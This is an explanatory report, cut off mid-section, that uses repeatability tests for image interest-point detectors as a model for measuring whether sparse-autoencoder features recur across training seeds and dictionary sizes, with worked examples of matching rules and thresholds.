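# Repeatability as a test for interpretability features: whether sparse-autoencoder features recur across training seeds and model sizes

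## Interest points, sparse autoencoders and the question of recurrence

Computer vision researchers use repeatability to judge software that picks out points in images. Given two photographs of the same building, a good detector should pick out mostly the same window corners in both. A similar test applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts that a person can understand. An SAE trained on a language model might yield one part for percent signs and another for adverbs such as "often". If someone retrains the SAE from a different random start, gives it room for more parts, or trains it on another language model, the new SAE may recover only some of these parts. The comparison with image points is this report's own and does not come from the SAE literature, which usually uses the terms "stability",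 "consistency" or "reproducibility".

### Interest points

An interest point is a place in an image where the brightness changes in two directions. Examples in *Evaluation of Interest Point Detectors* (Schmid, Mohr and Bauckhage, 2000) include corners, junctions, black dots on a white background, the endings of branches and any spot with enough texture. One detector tested in the paper marked 317 such points on Van Gogh's painting of a sower.

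The Harris detector, which Harris and Stephens published in 1988, finds corners by measuring how the brightness inside a small window on the image changes when the window moves slightly. Over a blank wall, the brightness stays the same whichever way the window moves. Over a straight edge, it stays the same as the window slides along the edge but changes as the window crosses it. At a corner, it changes whichever way the window moves. The detector summarises these changes in a two-by-two matrix, built from the rates at which brightness changes across and down the image. The matrix's two eigenvalues measure the change along its two main directions. Both are large at a corner, only one is large on an edge, and neither is large on a blank patch.

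In practice the detector scores each location by the product of the eigenvalues minus 0.06 times the square of their sum. Eigenvalues of 10 and 8 give 80 − 0.06 × 324, or about 60.6. Eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, as on an edge, give 1 − 0.06 × 102, or about −5.1, so the detector does not select the edge.

Image matching depends on finding the same points in different images. To recover a building's shape from two photographs, a program pairs each point in one photograph with the point in the other that shows the same part of the building, then calculates depth from how the points shift between photographs. If the detector that picks out these points finds a window corner in only one photograph, the program can't pair it. Schmid and colleagues therefore measured the repeatability rate, roughly the share of points that a detector finds in both images. They also measured how distinctive the surroundings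 of each point are, because a program has to tell the points apart before it can pair them.

Other tests compared a detector's output with features that people had marked by hand. Schmid and colleagues objected that such markings are subjective and limit how complex the test images can be. Repeatability needs no hand-marked features, which also makes it attractive for SAEs, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model contains.

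### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. These vectors hold the model's intermediate results, but a person can't tell what the raw numbers mean by reading them (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

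One way to interpret a network is to study its neurons one at a time. A neuron is a single unit that combines many inputs into one number, and a researcher can collect the images or texts that make this number large and look for a common theme. Early work often found no common theme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and letting concepts share them. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly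 perpendicular, and concepts that rarely occur together would interfere very little. If the superposition explanation is right, a researcher has to find the directions before interpreting anything, and SAEs are a tool for finding them.

This account of neurons is now in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that most of its neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata, a co-author of that study, also argues in an essay that researchers misread the early examples of superposition, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

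In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires on prompts that look unrelated, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about the writer of the Gospel of John, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

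Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons, and a neuron can add one concept at a time yet serve different concepts on different occasions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic and that learned dictionaries can expand them into cleaner components. But SAEs now look less like the only option, and neurons have one clear advantage. They are fixed once the model is trained, whereas SAE features depend on a second round of training that might have gone differently.

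### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a form that splits into two equations:

z = TopK(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here x is the activation vector from the base model, the network under study. The list z has one entry for each unit of the SAE, called a latent. The encoder, made up of the matrix E and the offsets e, gives each latent a score that is high when x points along that latent's encoder vector. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z is sparse, meaning mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction, a column of D, and adds the results and a constant offset d to get x̂, the reconstruction of x.

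The columns of D form the dictionary, and they usually far outnumber the entries in the activation vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, about 170 for each entry in the vector.

In a toy example with four latents, suppose x = (1.28, 1.54, 3), the offsets are zero, k is 2, and each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder direction.

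| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.28 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.54 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 3). It differs from x by 0.08 in one entry and 0.06 in another, so the squared error is 0.01. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and adjusts E, e, D and d to make this error small over many activation vectors.

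Older SAEs have no TopK step. They set only the negative scores to zero, an operation known as ReLU, and rely on a penalty to keep most latents silent. Their training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error, the second is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how much that sum counts. This is an L1 penalty, and an SAE trained with it is an L1 SAE. Gao and colleagues note that the penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero. In their tests, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU for the same number of active latents.

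The toy case also shows that the choice of directions depends on λ and on which directions the SAE has learned. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could reproduce x exactly, with activations that sum to 5.82. Latents 3 and 4 leave an error of 0.01, but their activations sum to only 5. With λ at 0.1, the two-latent version has the lower loss, 0.51 against 0.582. With λ at 0.01, the exact version does, 0.0582 against 0.06. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same vector. An SAE that never learned direction 4 could still reconstruct x perfectly, but a person reading its latents would get a different account of what x contains.

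### Judging the result

Researchers usually score a reconstruction by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation vector. If the average in the toy case were zero, guessing it would give a squared error of 13.01, and the SAE would explain 1 − 0.01/13.01, or about 99.9%, of the variance. In practice, researchers compute explained variance over a large sample of vectors.

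A dictionary can score well without being the right one. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a direction for every possible vector, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying. A high score can also understate how much performance is lost. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on a common measure of how well GPT-4's predictive performance is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. By a stricter measure, the altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

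Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. That SAE has 16 million latents, so more than a million were still dead. Including dead latents in the total lowers the measured rate of recurrence, whether or not the latents that fire recur.

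Paulo and Belrose distinguish latents from features. A latent is a piece of the SAE, made up of an encoder vector and its decoder direction, and a feature is the concept that the latent may represent. In one of their SAEs, latent 1817 responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". In another, trained from a different seed, latent 66 does the same. The two latents appear to represent the same feature. Their numbers are arbitrary, since the latents of an SAE have no natural order.

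Researchers usually decide whether two latents represent the same feature by comparing their directions with cosine similarity. To calculate it, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy case, direction 4 has a similarity of 0.8 to direction 2 and 0.6 to direction 1. The two latents for adverbs of frequency have a similarity of 0.97.

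### Why recurrence matters

Some researchers hoped to find all of a model's features, not just a useful set. Paulo and Belrose cite Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah, who in 2023 gave "a model will never lie" as an example of a property worth checking. One feature might be enough to show that a model sometimes represents a falsehood as useful, but an inspector would need every feature to show that it never does, because a missing feature could be the one that matters.

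Paulo and Belrose argue that this hope seems to assume that the network has a single, objective decomposition that SAEs can find. Retraining tests this assumption. If two runs on the same activations produce different lists of features, and the features in both are real, then neither list is complete. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the seed produces partly different features.

The leading teams no longer organise their work around the hope of fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this was historically the aim of Anthropic's team, but that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already described a similar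 shift at Google DeepMind.

Recurrence matters even for more modest uses of SAEs. An investigator who explains a model's bad behaviour by pointing to one feature needs some reason to think the feature belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the SAE's random initialization.

### Four kinds of change

A claim that features "recur" can mean several things, depending on what changed between the runs. The smallest change is a new seed for the SAE. Paulo and Belrose kept the base model, the data and the data order the same, so any failure to recur came from the SAE's own training. Changing the dictionary size also leaves the base model alone, but the larger dictionary has more latents, so some of them must go unpaired. A broad feature in a small dictionary may also split into several narrower ones in a large dictionary, and whether the broad feature has then recurred depends on how recurrence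 is defined.

Retraining the base model from a new seed is a more drastic change, because the 50th entry of an activation vector in one network has no particular relation to the 50th entry in the other, even if the two networks behave almost identically. Cosine similarity between their SAEs' directions therefore means little unless researchers first find a mapping between the two spaces. They can instead compare which texts make the latents fire. Changing the base model's size usually gives the vectors different numbers of entries, which leaves cosine similarity undefined. Dictionary size also becomes a concern, since Gao and colleagues found that larger base models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. A feature missing from the larger model's SAE may be absent from the model itself, or the dictionary may have been too small to include it.

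## How repeatability is measured for interest points

To measure recurrence after any of these changes, researchers need to decide which items could have recurred and how close two items must be to count as the same one. Schmid and colleagues answered both questions for interest points, but later researchers found flaws in their answers.

### The repeatability rate

The test starts with two photographs of the same flat scene, such as a painting. Between them the camera turns, moves or zooms, or the light changes. For a flat scene, a single mapping called a homography takes every location in one photograph to the location in the other that shows the same spot:

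xᵢ = H₁ᵢ x₁

Here x₁ is a location in image 1, xᵢ is the corresponding location in image i, and H₁ᵢ is a three-by-three matrix that can represent shifts, rotations, enlargements and perspective distortion. A scene with depth generally has no such mapping, because a spot's location in image i also depends on its distance from the camera.

The detector runs separately on each image. Schmid and colleagues then use the homography to discard any point that falls outside the other image, since the detector could not have found it in both. This leaves n₁ points in image 1 and nᵢ points in image i, all within the part of the scene that both images show.

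Detectors rarely mark exactly the same spot twice, so the test allows a tolerance, ε. A point is repeated if the detector marks something in the other image less than ε pixels from the predicted location. With R(ε) as the set of pairs that meet this condition, the repeatability rate is

r(ε) = |R(ε)| / min(n₁, nᵢ)

The denominator is the smaller of the two images' point counts because a close-up shows more detail than a distant shot, so it yields extra points that can't have matches in the distant shot.

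Suppose two images are each 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and everything appears 100 pixels further left in the second. The homography subtracts 100 from each horizontal coordinate. The detector marks five points in the first image and six in the second.

| Point in image 1 | Predicted location in image 2 | Detection nearby | Distance in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (150, 80) | (50, 80) | (51, 80) | 1 |
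| B (220, 140) | (120, 140) | (120, 141) | 1 |
| C (300, 200) | (200, 200) | (203, 200) | 3 |
| D (350, 60) | (250, 60) | none | – |
| E (40, 120) | (−60, 120), outside the image | – | – |

Point E is excluded, and so is a detection at (350, 90) in the second image, because it corresponds to (450, 90) in the first, beyond the edge. Two other detections in the second image, at (60, 200) and (180, 250), match nothing in the first. That leaves four points in the first image and five in the second. At a tolerance of 1.5 pixels, A and B are repeated and the rate is 2/4, or 50%. At 3.5 pixels, C also counts and the rate is 75%.

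The repeatability rate is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if each point belongs to at most one pair, though Schmid and colleagues state that it always does. If the first image has one point and the second has two within ε of its predicted location, the formula divides two pairs by one point and gives a rate of 2. Such cases are rare when points are far apart, and later versions of the test rule them out by matching points one to one.

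### Finding the true correspondence

Researchers have to compute the homography without using the detector under test. If they fitted it to the detected points, they would be choosing the mapping that makes those points line up, which could hide the detector's errors. Schmid and colleagues instead used an overhead projector to cast black dots on the scene. They kept the scene and projector still and took two photographs at each camera position, one without the dots and one with them. They then located the centres of the dots to a fraction of a pixel and computed the homography from those.

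The researchers can use the dots to work out where each spot on the scene appears in each photograph, but not which spots are features. Hand-marked images are subjective, but they can be used to count the features a detector missed and the ones it reported wrongly. A detector's repeatability score, however, does not fall when the detector misses the same corner in every photograph, and it rises when the detector marks the same meaningless speck every time.

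Schmid and colleagues also considered judging detectors by how well they work as part of a larger system, such as one that recognises cars. They accepted that this is closer to what users care about, but thought the results would be hard to generalise beyond that system.

They argued that using only flat scenes was not a real limitation, because the extra points in a solid scene come from shadows and from objects hiding one another, and a test shouldn't count such unreliable points. Later results suggest that the restriction does matter. For *Interesting Interest Points* (2011), Aanæs, Dahl and Steenstrup Pedersen photographed 60 three-dimensional scenes, including model houses, fruit and fabric, from 119 positions each. A robot arm held the camera, so they knew its position precisely, and they measured the surfaces by projecting striped patterns onto them. They could then check whether two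 detections showed the same spot without comparing how the spots looked.

On the flat painting, moving a lamp through an arc of about 90 degrees did not change the best detector's rate at a tolerance of 1.5 pixels. In the solid scenes, however, Aanæs and colleagues found that changing the direction of the light reduced recurrence about as much as moving the camera did. Both studies ranked a version of the Harris detector first overall and found that it fails when the scale changes a lot.

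### Results for the Harris detector

Schmid and colleagues compared six detectors. An improved Harris detector, which computes brightness changes with a smoother filter, performed best. The standard version gave its worst results when the image was rotated by 45 degrees, because its filter does not respond equally in all directions.

At a tolerance of 1.5 pixels, the improved detector had a repeatability rate of 91% after a rotation of 38 degrees and 89% after one of 116 degrees. Zooming reduced the rate much more, to 54% when the scale changed by a factor of 1.5 and to 1% at a factor of 4.1. This happens because the detector's window has a fixed size in pixels, so zooming changes how much of the scene it covers, whereas rotation does not.

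Repeatability falls slightly short of 100% even when the scene doesn't change, because camera noise differs from shot to shot. The improved detector reached nearly 100% within 1.5 pixels. When the camera moved in an arc around the painting, from about −50 to 50 degrees, the rate stayed above 60% for all but one photograph.

All these figures depend on the tolerance. Repeatability rates under a change of viewpoint fell much faster at a tolerance of 0.5 pixels than at 1.5. Smoothing an image before detection makes points more repeatable but locates them less accurately, so a large tolerance can favour a detector that is repeatable but imprecise.

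With a large tolerance, unrelated points can also match by accident. Schmid and colleagues limited this by keeping ε at 1.5 pixels or less in images where the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour was about 10 pixels. Points scattered at random with that average spacing would have a density of one per 400 square pixels. A circle of radius 1.5 pixels covers about 7 square pixels, so the chance of finding an unrelated point inside it is a little under 2%. With a radius of 5 pixels, the chance would be about 18%. By this rough estimate, the 54% is far above chance and the 1% is no better than chance. Schmid and colleagues warn that beyond a scale change of about 2.5, the results come mainly from accidental matches, because the detectors find many more points in textured areas.

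### Information content

A detector might mark every tile corner in both photographs of a tiled wall, but a program that compares the corners can't match each one to its counterpart, because they look alike. Schmid and colleagues' second criterion, information content, measures how much the surroundings of the points vary.

They ran each detector on 1,000 images and described the surroundings of each point with four numbers, calculated from local brightness changes in a way that rotation does not affect. They sorted these descriptions into cells of equal size, so that points with similar surroundings fell into the same cell, and computed the entropy

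H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of points in cell j. If every point falls into one cell, the entropy is 0. If the points spread evenly over four cells, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

The improved Harris detector scored highest, at 6.05, and randomly chosen points scored 3.30. Schmid and colleagues estimate from this difference that random points are about 15.6 times as likely as Harris points to have indistinguishable surroundings.

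Repeatability and information content do not always rank detectors the same way. A detector that finds intersections of line segments had the worst repeatability under rotation but the third-highest information content. Another, which applies the Harris test only along contours, was one of the two most repeatable under changes of scale but ranked fourth of five on information content.

### From points to regions

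Many later detectors report a region around each point, usually a circle or an ellipse. The region grows with the feature, so a corner that looks twice as large after a zoom should get a region twice as wide. The distance between two centres does not show whether two regions cover the same part of the scene. Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparison of Affine Region Detectors*, used the homography to project one region onto the other image and then calculated an overlap error:

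overlap error = 1 − (area of intersection / area of union)

In their main experiments, two regions matched if the error was below 0.40. Two circles of radius 10 pixels would match with centres 3 pixels apart (an error of about 0.32) but not 5 pixels apart (about 0.48). The denominator of the repeatability rate was still the smaller of the two counts. *SSMB* (2026), a detector for photographs with motion blur, uses the same threshold and denominator.

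Large regions pass this test more easily, since a shift of 3 pixels matters less for a circle of radius 100 than for one of radius 10. A detector could therefore raise its score by reporting bigger regions. To prevent this, Mikolajczyk and colleagues rescaled each pair before comparing it, so that the region in the reference image had a radius of 30 pixels. But this makes the test very easy for small regions to pass. Rey-Otero, Delbracio and Morel (2014), in *Comparing Feature Detectors*, point out that two circles of radius 1 can count as repeated with their centres 12 pixels apart, which leaves a gap of 10 pixels between the circles.

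Chance contributes much more to scores on such a lenient test than it did in the experiments with projected dots. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Large scale evaluation of local image feature detectors on homography datasets*, included "detectors" that place points at random. On 580 pairs of images, random points scored 23% on average, while the best real detector scored 62%. The random score dropped to 9% when the regions also varied in size, and to 4% when they varied in shape as well. On a set of webcam images in which only the lighting changed, random points scored 32%. The widely used SIFT detector, which looks for blobs, scored 40% there, only 8 percentage points more than random points.

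Accidental matches also become more common as the number of detections grows, and large SAE dictionaries have the same problem. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore compared detectors at equal counts, using the 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 strongest detections in each image, and let each region match at most once.

The choice of denominator matters too. Ehsan, Kanwal and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Repeatability Measures for Evaluating the Performance of Feature Detectors*, object to dividing by the smaller count. Suppose blur leaves a detector with only a few very prominent points. Those few may all recur, and the rate then looks excellent even though the detector has lost most of what it found in the sharp image. They propose two alternatives:

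repeated points / points in the reference image

2 × repeated points / (points in the reference image + points in the other image)

In the example with points A to E, the standard rate and the first alternative both give 2/4, or 50%, and the second alternative gives 4/9, or 44%. If the second photograph were the reference, the first alternative would give 2/5, or 40%.

Ehsan and colleagues tested the formulas on six detectors and eight sets of images by comparing each rate with the number of correct matches a program then made. The average correlation was 0.844 for the standard rate and about 0.97 for both alternatives. For one detector on a set of increasingly blurred photographs of trees, the correlation with the standard rate was −0.59. But the test somewhat favours the alternatives, because it compares each rate with a raw count of matches, and a rate whose denominator stays nearly fixed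 behaves much like a raw count. Each correlation for a single detector and image set is also based on only a handful of image pairs.

### Redundant detections

None of these denominators corrects for a detector that reports the same point several times. Rey-Otero and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary detector, DET, and a copy called DET2 that reports every detection twice. If DET finds 100 points in each image and 50 recur, DET2 finds 200 and 100 recur, so both have a repeatability rate of 50%. DET2's extra points add no information, but they still have to be described and compared.

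The correction gives each detection a mask, a smooth bump over the image area used to describe it. Each mask sums to 1 over the image, so the sum of all the masks is the number of detections, K. Taking only the highest mask value at each pixel and summing over the image gives K_nr, the number of non-redundant detections, which is smaller than K when masks overlap. Two identical detections have a K_nr of 1, and two that don't overlap have a K_nr of 2. Two with the same centre but very different sizes have a K_nr close to 2, which makes sense because one describes a fine detail and the other its wider surroundings.

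The non-redundant repeatability rate is K_nr for the repeated detections, divided by the number of detections in whichever of the two images has fewer. If DET's 50 repeated points don't overlap one another, it still scores 50%, because it has 100 detections. DET2 has the same K_nr of 50 but 200 detections, so it scores 25%.

Rey-Otero and colleagues applied both rates to twelve real detectors on eight sequences of six photographs each. They used the overlap error without the rescaling to 30 pixels. The averages for five of the detectors show how much redundancy varies:

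| Detector | Detections per image | Standard repeatability | K_nr / K for all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-Laplace | 3,582 | 51.7% | 0.03 |
| MSER | 670 | 44.9% | 0.51 |
| Harris-Laplace | 1,465 | 42.9% | 0.07 |
| SFOP | 1,410 | 25.9% | 0.20 |
| SIFT | 4,077 | 22.9% | 0.24 |

Hessian-Laplace, which mostly finds blobs, has the highest standard rate of the detectors tested, but it does poorly under the corrected rate because its detections overlap so heavily that they amount to about 3% of their nominal number. MSER, which finds regions of uniform contrast, and IBR, another region detector, have the highest average corrected rates. SIFT comes close to them with far more detections than either, so Rey-Otero and colleagues prefer it for most purposes. SFOP, which looks for junctions and circles, has a lower standard rate than the Harris-based detectors in all eight sequences but a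 higher corrected rate in seven.

They also checked the new ranking against actual matching, using the same descriptor for every detector. Hessian-Laplace produced an average of 645 correct matches per image pair, against 308 for SIFT. Once they discounted overlapping matches, SIFT or a slight variant of it led in most sequences. A raw count of matches would have favoured the old ranking, so the test supports the new one only if overlapping matches are worth less. That is plausible for a program that has to align whole images, since many matches crowded into one area give little information about the rest of the image.

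The corrected rate also does not penalise tightly clustered points if their masks don't overlap. A detector called SIFER, for example, places many of its points in tight clusters, and those with non-overlapping masks go unpenalised.

### Learned detectors

Recent work also uses repeatability as a training objective. In *RaCo*, Shenoi, Lindenberger and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to pick out points by showing it two distorted crops of the same photograph. They apply the distortion themselves, so they know the homography exactly and don't need projected dots or human labels. The network receives a reward of 1 for each point that lands within 1.2 pixels of a detection in the other crop, and almost nothing for any other point.

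For testing, Shenoi and colleagues calculate the share of points that recur separately for each image and average the two. In the example with points A to E, this gives the average of 2/4 and 2/5, or 45%. They make every detector return the same number of points. They then measure how accurately a program can work out the camera's movement from the points, after pairing them by the true geometry so that differences in description play no part. On ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the results were as follows:

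| Detector | Repeatability at 3 pixels | Camera-movement score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| RaCo | 47.2% | 92.5 |
| DaD | 46.5% | 94.5 |
| ALIKED | 43.9% | 90.3 |
| DISK | 43.1% | 85.0 |
| SuperPoint | 42.6% | 92.9 |
| SIFT | 34.6% | 85.2 |

RaCo is the most repeatable detector but comes third on camera movement. DISK and SuperPoint are almost equally repeatable, yet SuperPoint scores nearly 8 points higher on camera movement. Across the six detectors, the correlation between repeatability and the camera-movement score is about 0.7. On MegaDepth, a set of tourist photographs, it is about 0.94. Repeatability is therefore a useful guide to matching performance, but a poor way to choose between detectors with similar repeatability.

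Pakulev, Vakhitov and Ferrer (2025) argue in *Good Keypoints for the Two-View Geometry Estimation Problem* that a good point must be repeatable and also have a small expected measurement error. They explain that a point recurring 2 pixels from its true location counts as repeated at a tolerance of 3 pixels, but still introduces an error into any calculation that uses it.

Their main evidence comes from two detectors that differ only in how they rank the same pool of candidate points. The older one, Shi-Tomasi, had a repeatability of 0.579 on a standard benchmark. Their own, BoNeSS-ST, which accounts for measurement error, had a repeatability of only 0.504 but gave better estimates of the camera's rotation on all four datasets they tried. When they varied a setting that makes BoNeSS-ST favour points that survive larger changes of viewpoint, its repeatability ranged from 0.471 to 0.565, while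 its rotation score on one dataset stayed between 0.781 and 0.789.

Training for repeatability does not lead to a single set of points either. *DaD* (2025) found that such training produced several types of detector, which differed, for example, in whether they preferred light or dark points. To cover all the types, it trained one more network to imitate them. A detector that finds only dark points can be highly repeatable, and its score does not reflect the light points it misses.

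## The same measurement for learned dictionaries

The Harris detector marks the same points every time it runs on the same photograph, but an SAE's dictionary depends on its seed. A repeatability test for SAEs can therefore keep the data fixed and change only the seed. Each part of the test that Schmid and colleagues designed then has a counterpart:

| Interest points | SAEs retrained from a new seed |
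|---|---|
| Scene | The base model's activations at one layer |
| Image | One training run, with its own seed |
| Detector | The training recipe: type of SAE, dictionary size, sparsity and data |
| Detection | A latent, usually represented by its decoder direction |
| Homography | The identity map, which leaves every direction where it is |
| Tolerance of ε pixels | A minimum cosine similarity, usually 0.7 |
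| Common part of the scene | The latents that could have recurred, sometimes only those that still fire |
| Smaller of the two point counts | The number of latents, or the smaller number if the dictionaries differ in size |

Retraining from a new seed is more like the camera-noise test than any of the other image experiments. In that test, the best detector found nearly all of the same points again.

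### One activation space

Schmid and colleagues needed an overhead projector to find the homography H. If two SAEs train on the same layer of the same base model, their directions lie in the same activation space, so H is exactly the identity matrix and adds no error to the measurement. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in one dictionary should have the same direction in the other.

Both dictionaries have to be in the same units. Many training recipes subtract an average from the activations and rescale them before training the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fold these steps back into the SAE's weights after training, so that the directions refer to the original activations. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, comparing directions directly also fails when the base model is retrained, because the two activation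 spaces then differ by an unknown rotation.

The map applies to directions, not to the numbering of latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what the SAE computes, as long as each encoder vector moves together with its decoder direction. So a sound matching rule should score a shuffled copy at 100%. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this check on SAEs for image models, and the matching recovered the original order of every copy.

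### Which latents to count

Activation space has no boundary that could keep a latent from recurring, but researchers can still exclude dead latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts only latents that are active on its test data. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) count a latent as alive if its encoder vector and decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1, which excludes latents whose weights have shrunk to zero. In one of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, the same SAEs have a repeatability rate of 12.5% across all latents and 22.5% across only those that are alive.

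Measuring the recurrence rate only among alive latents can make an improvement look larger than it is. Jedryszek and Crook also trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that a penalty on the SAE's weights raised this rate from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also reduced the number of alive latents, from 16,384 to 1,699 in the configuration for which they give counts. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330 latents, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of recurring latents grew much less than the rate.

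### The threshold of 0.7

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, the best-scaled copy of one direction accounts for only 0.7², or 49%, of the other's squared length. Two perpendicular directions can also match the same third one. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have a similarity of 0.707 to (0.707, 0.707, 0). Still, two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so two directions 46 degrees apart are much closer than a typical random pair.

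The case for the 0.7 threshold is mostly empirical. Paulo and Belrose found that the best-matched pairs of latents from two SAEs fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs. In another, with a similarity of 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks.

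However, there is no sharp change at 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers the share of stable features for every type of SAE they tried, but doesn't change how the types rank. The threshold therefore matters less for comparing two kinds of SAE than for a claim such as "half the features recur". One remedy is to report the share at several thresholds. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, gives the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

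### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule finds each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and counts a match if the similarity is at least 0.7. Starting from A, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B2, so the rate is 3/3, or 100%. Starting from B, B1 matches A1 and B2 matches A3, but B3's highest similarity to any latent in A is only 0.40, so the rate is 2/3, or 67%.

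The 100% is misleading because the rule lets several latents in A match the same latent in B. A1 lies 18 degrees from B1 and A2 lies 32 degrees from it, so A1 and A2 are at most 50 degrees apart. They might be near-duplicates, or two narrower versions of one feature that B represents with a single latent. Either way, B has only one latent for both. The 100% also doesn't show that B3 is missing from A.

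Averaging the two directions helps a little, and in the example it gives 83%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains three runs and averages over all six ordered pairs, much as Shenoi and colleagues average over both images for interest points. Some researchers skip the threshold and average the nearest-neighbour similarities, which is called mean maximum cosine similarity. In the example, this score is 0.85 from A and 0.70 from B.

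The alternative is to give every latent its own partner. Three latents allow six possible pairings, and we use the one with the highest total similarity. Here that is A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.15 + 0.75 = 1.85. A2 and B3 are paired only because each needs a partner. Any pairing that matches A2 with B1 totals at most 1.70. Two of the three pairs reach 0.7, so the rate is 67% whichever dictionary comes first.

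Nobody can try every pairing of thousands of latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that one comparison of two dictionaries with 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. Finding nearest neighbours takes much less computation, which is one reason Gerasimov and colleagues use them to compare dozens of SAEs.

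One-to-one pairing has flaws too. If B splits a feature of A into two, at most one of the two can match it. The algorithm also maximises total similarity rather than the number of matches. For example, suppose each dictionary has two latents. A's first latent has similarities of 0.99 and 0.72 with B's first and second, and A's second has similarities of 0.72 and 0.50. The algorithm pairs first with first and second with second, which totals 1.49 but gives only one match. The other pairing totals 1.44 and gives two.

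The choice between these two rules has made little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that match under each rule and found that the number in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour, and that the exceptions are latents whose nearest neighbour already has another partner. But both teams compared dictionaries of equal size, trained with the same recipe. The results would differ more if one dictionary contained many near-duplicates, as A does in the example.

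### PW-MCC

Song and colleagues propose a score that uses one-to-one pairing but no threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

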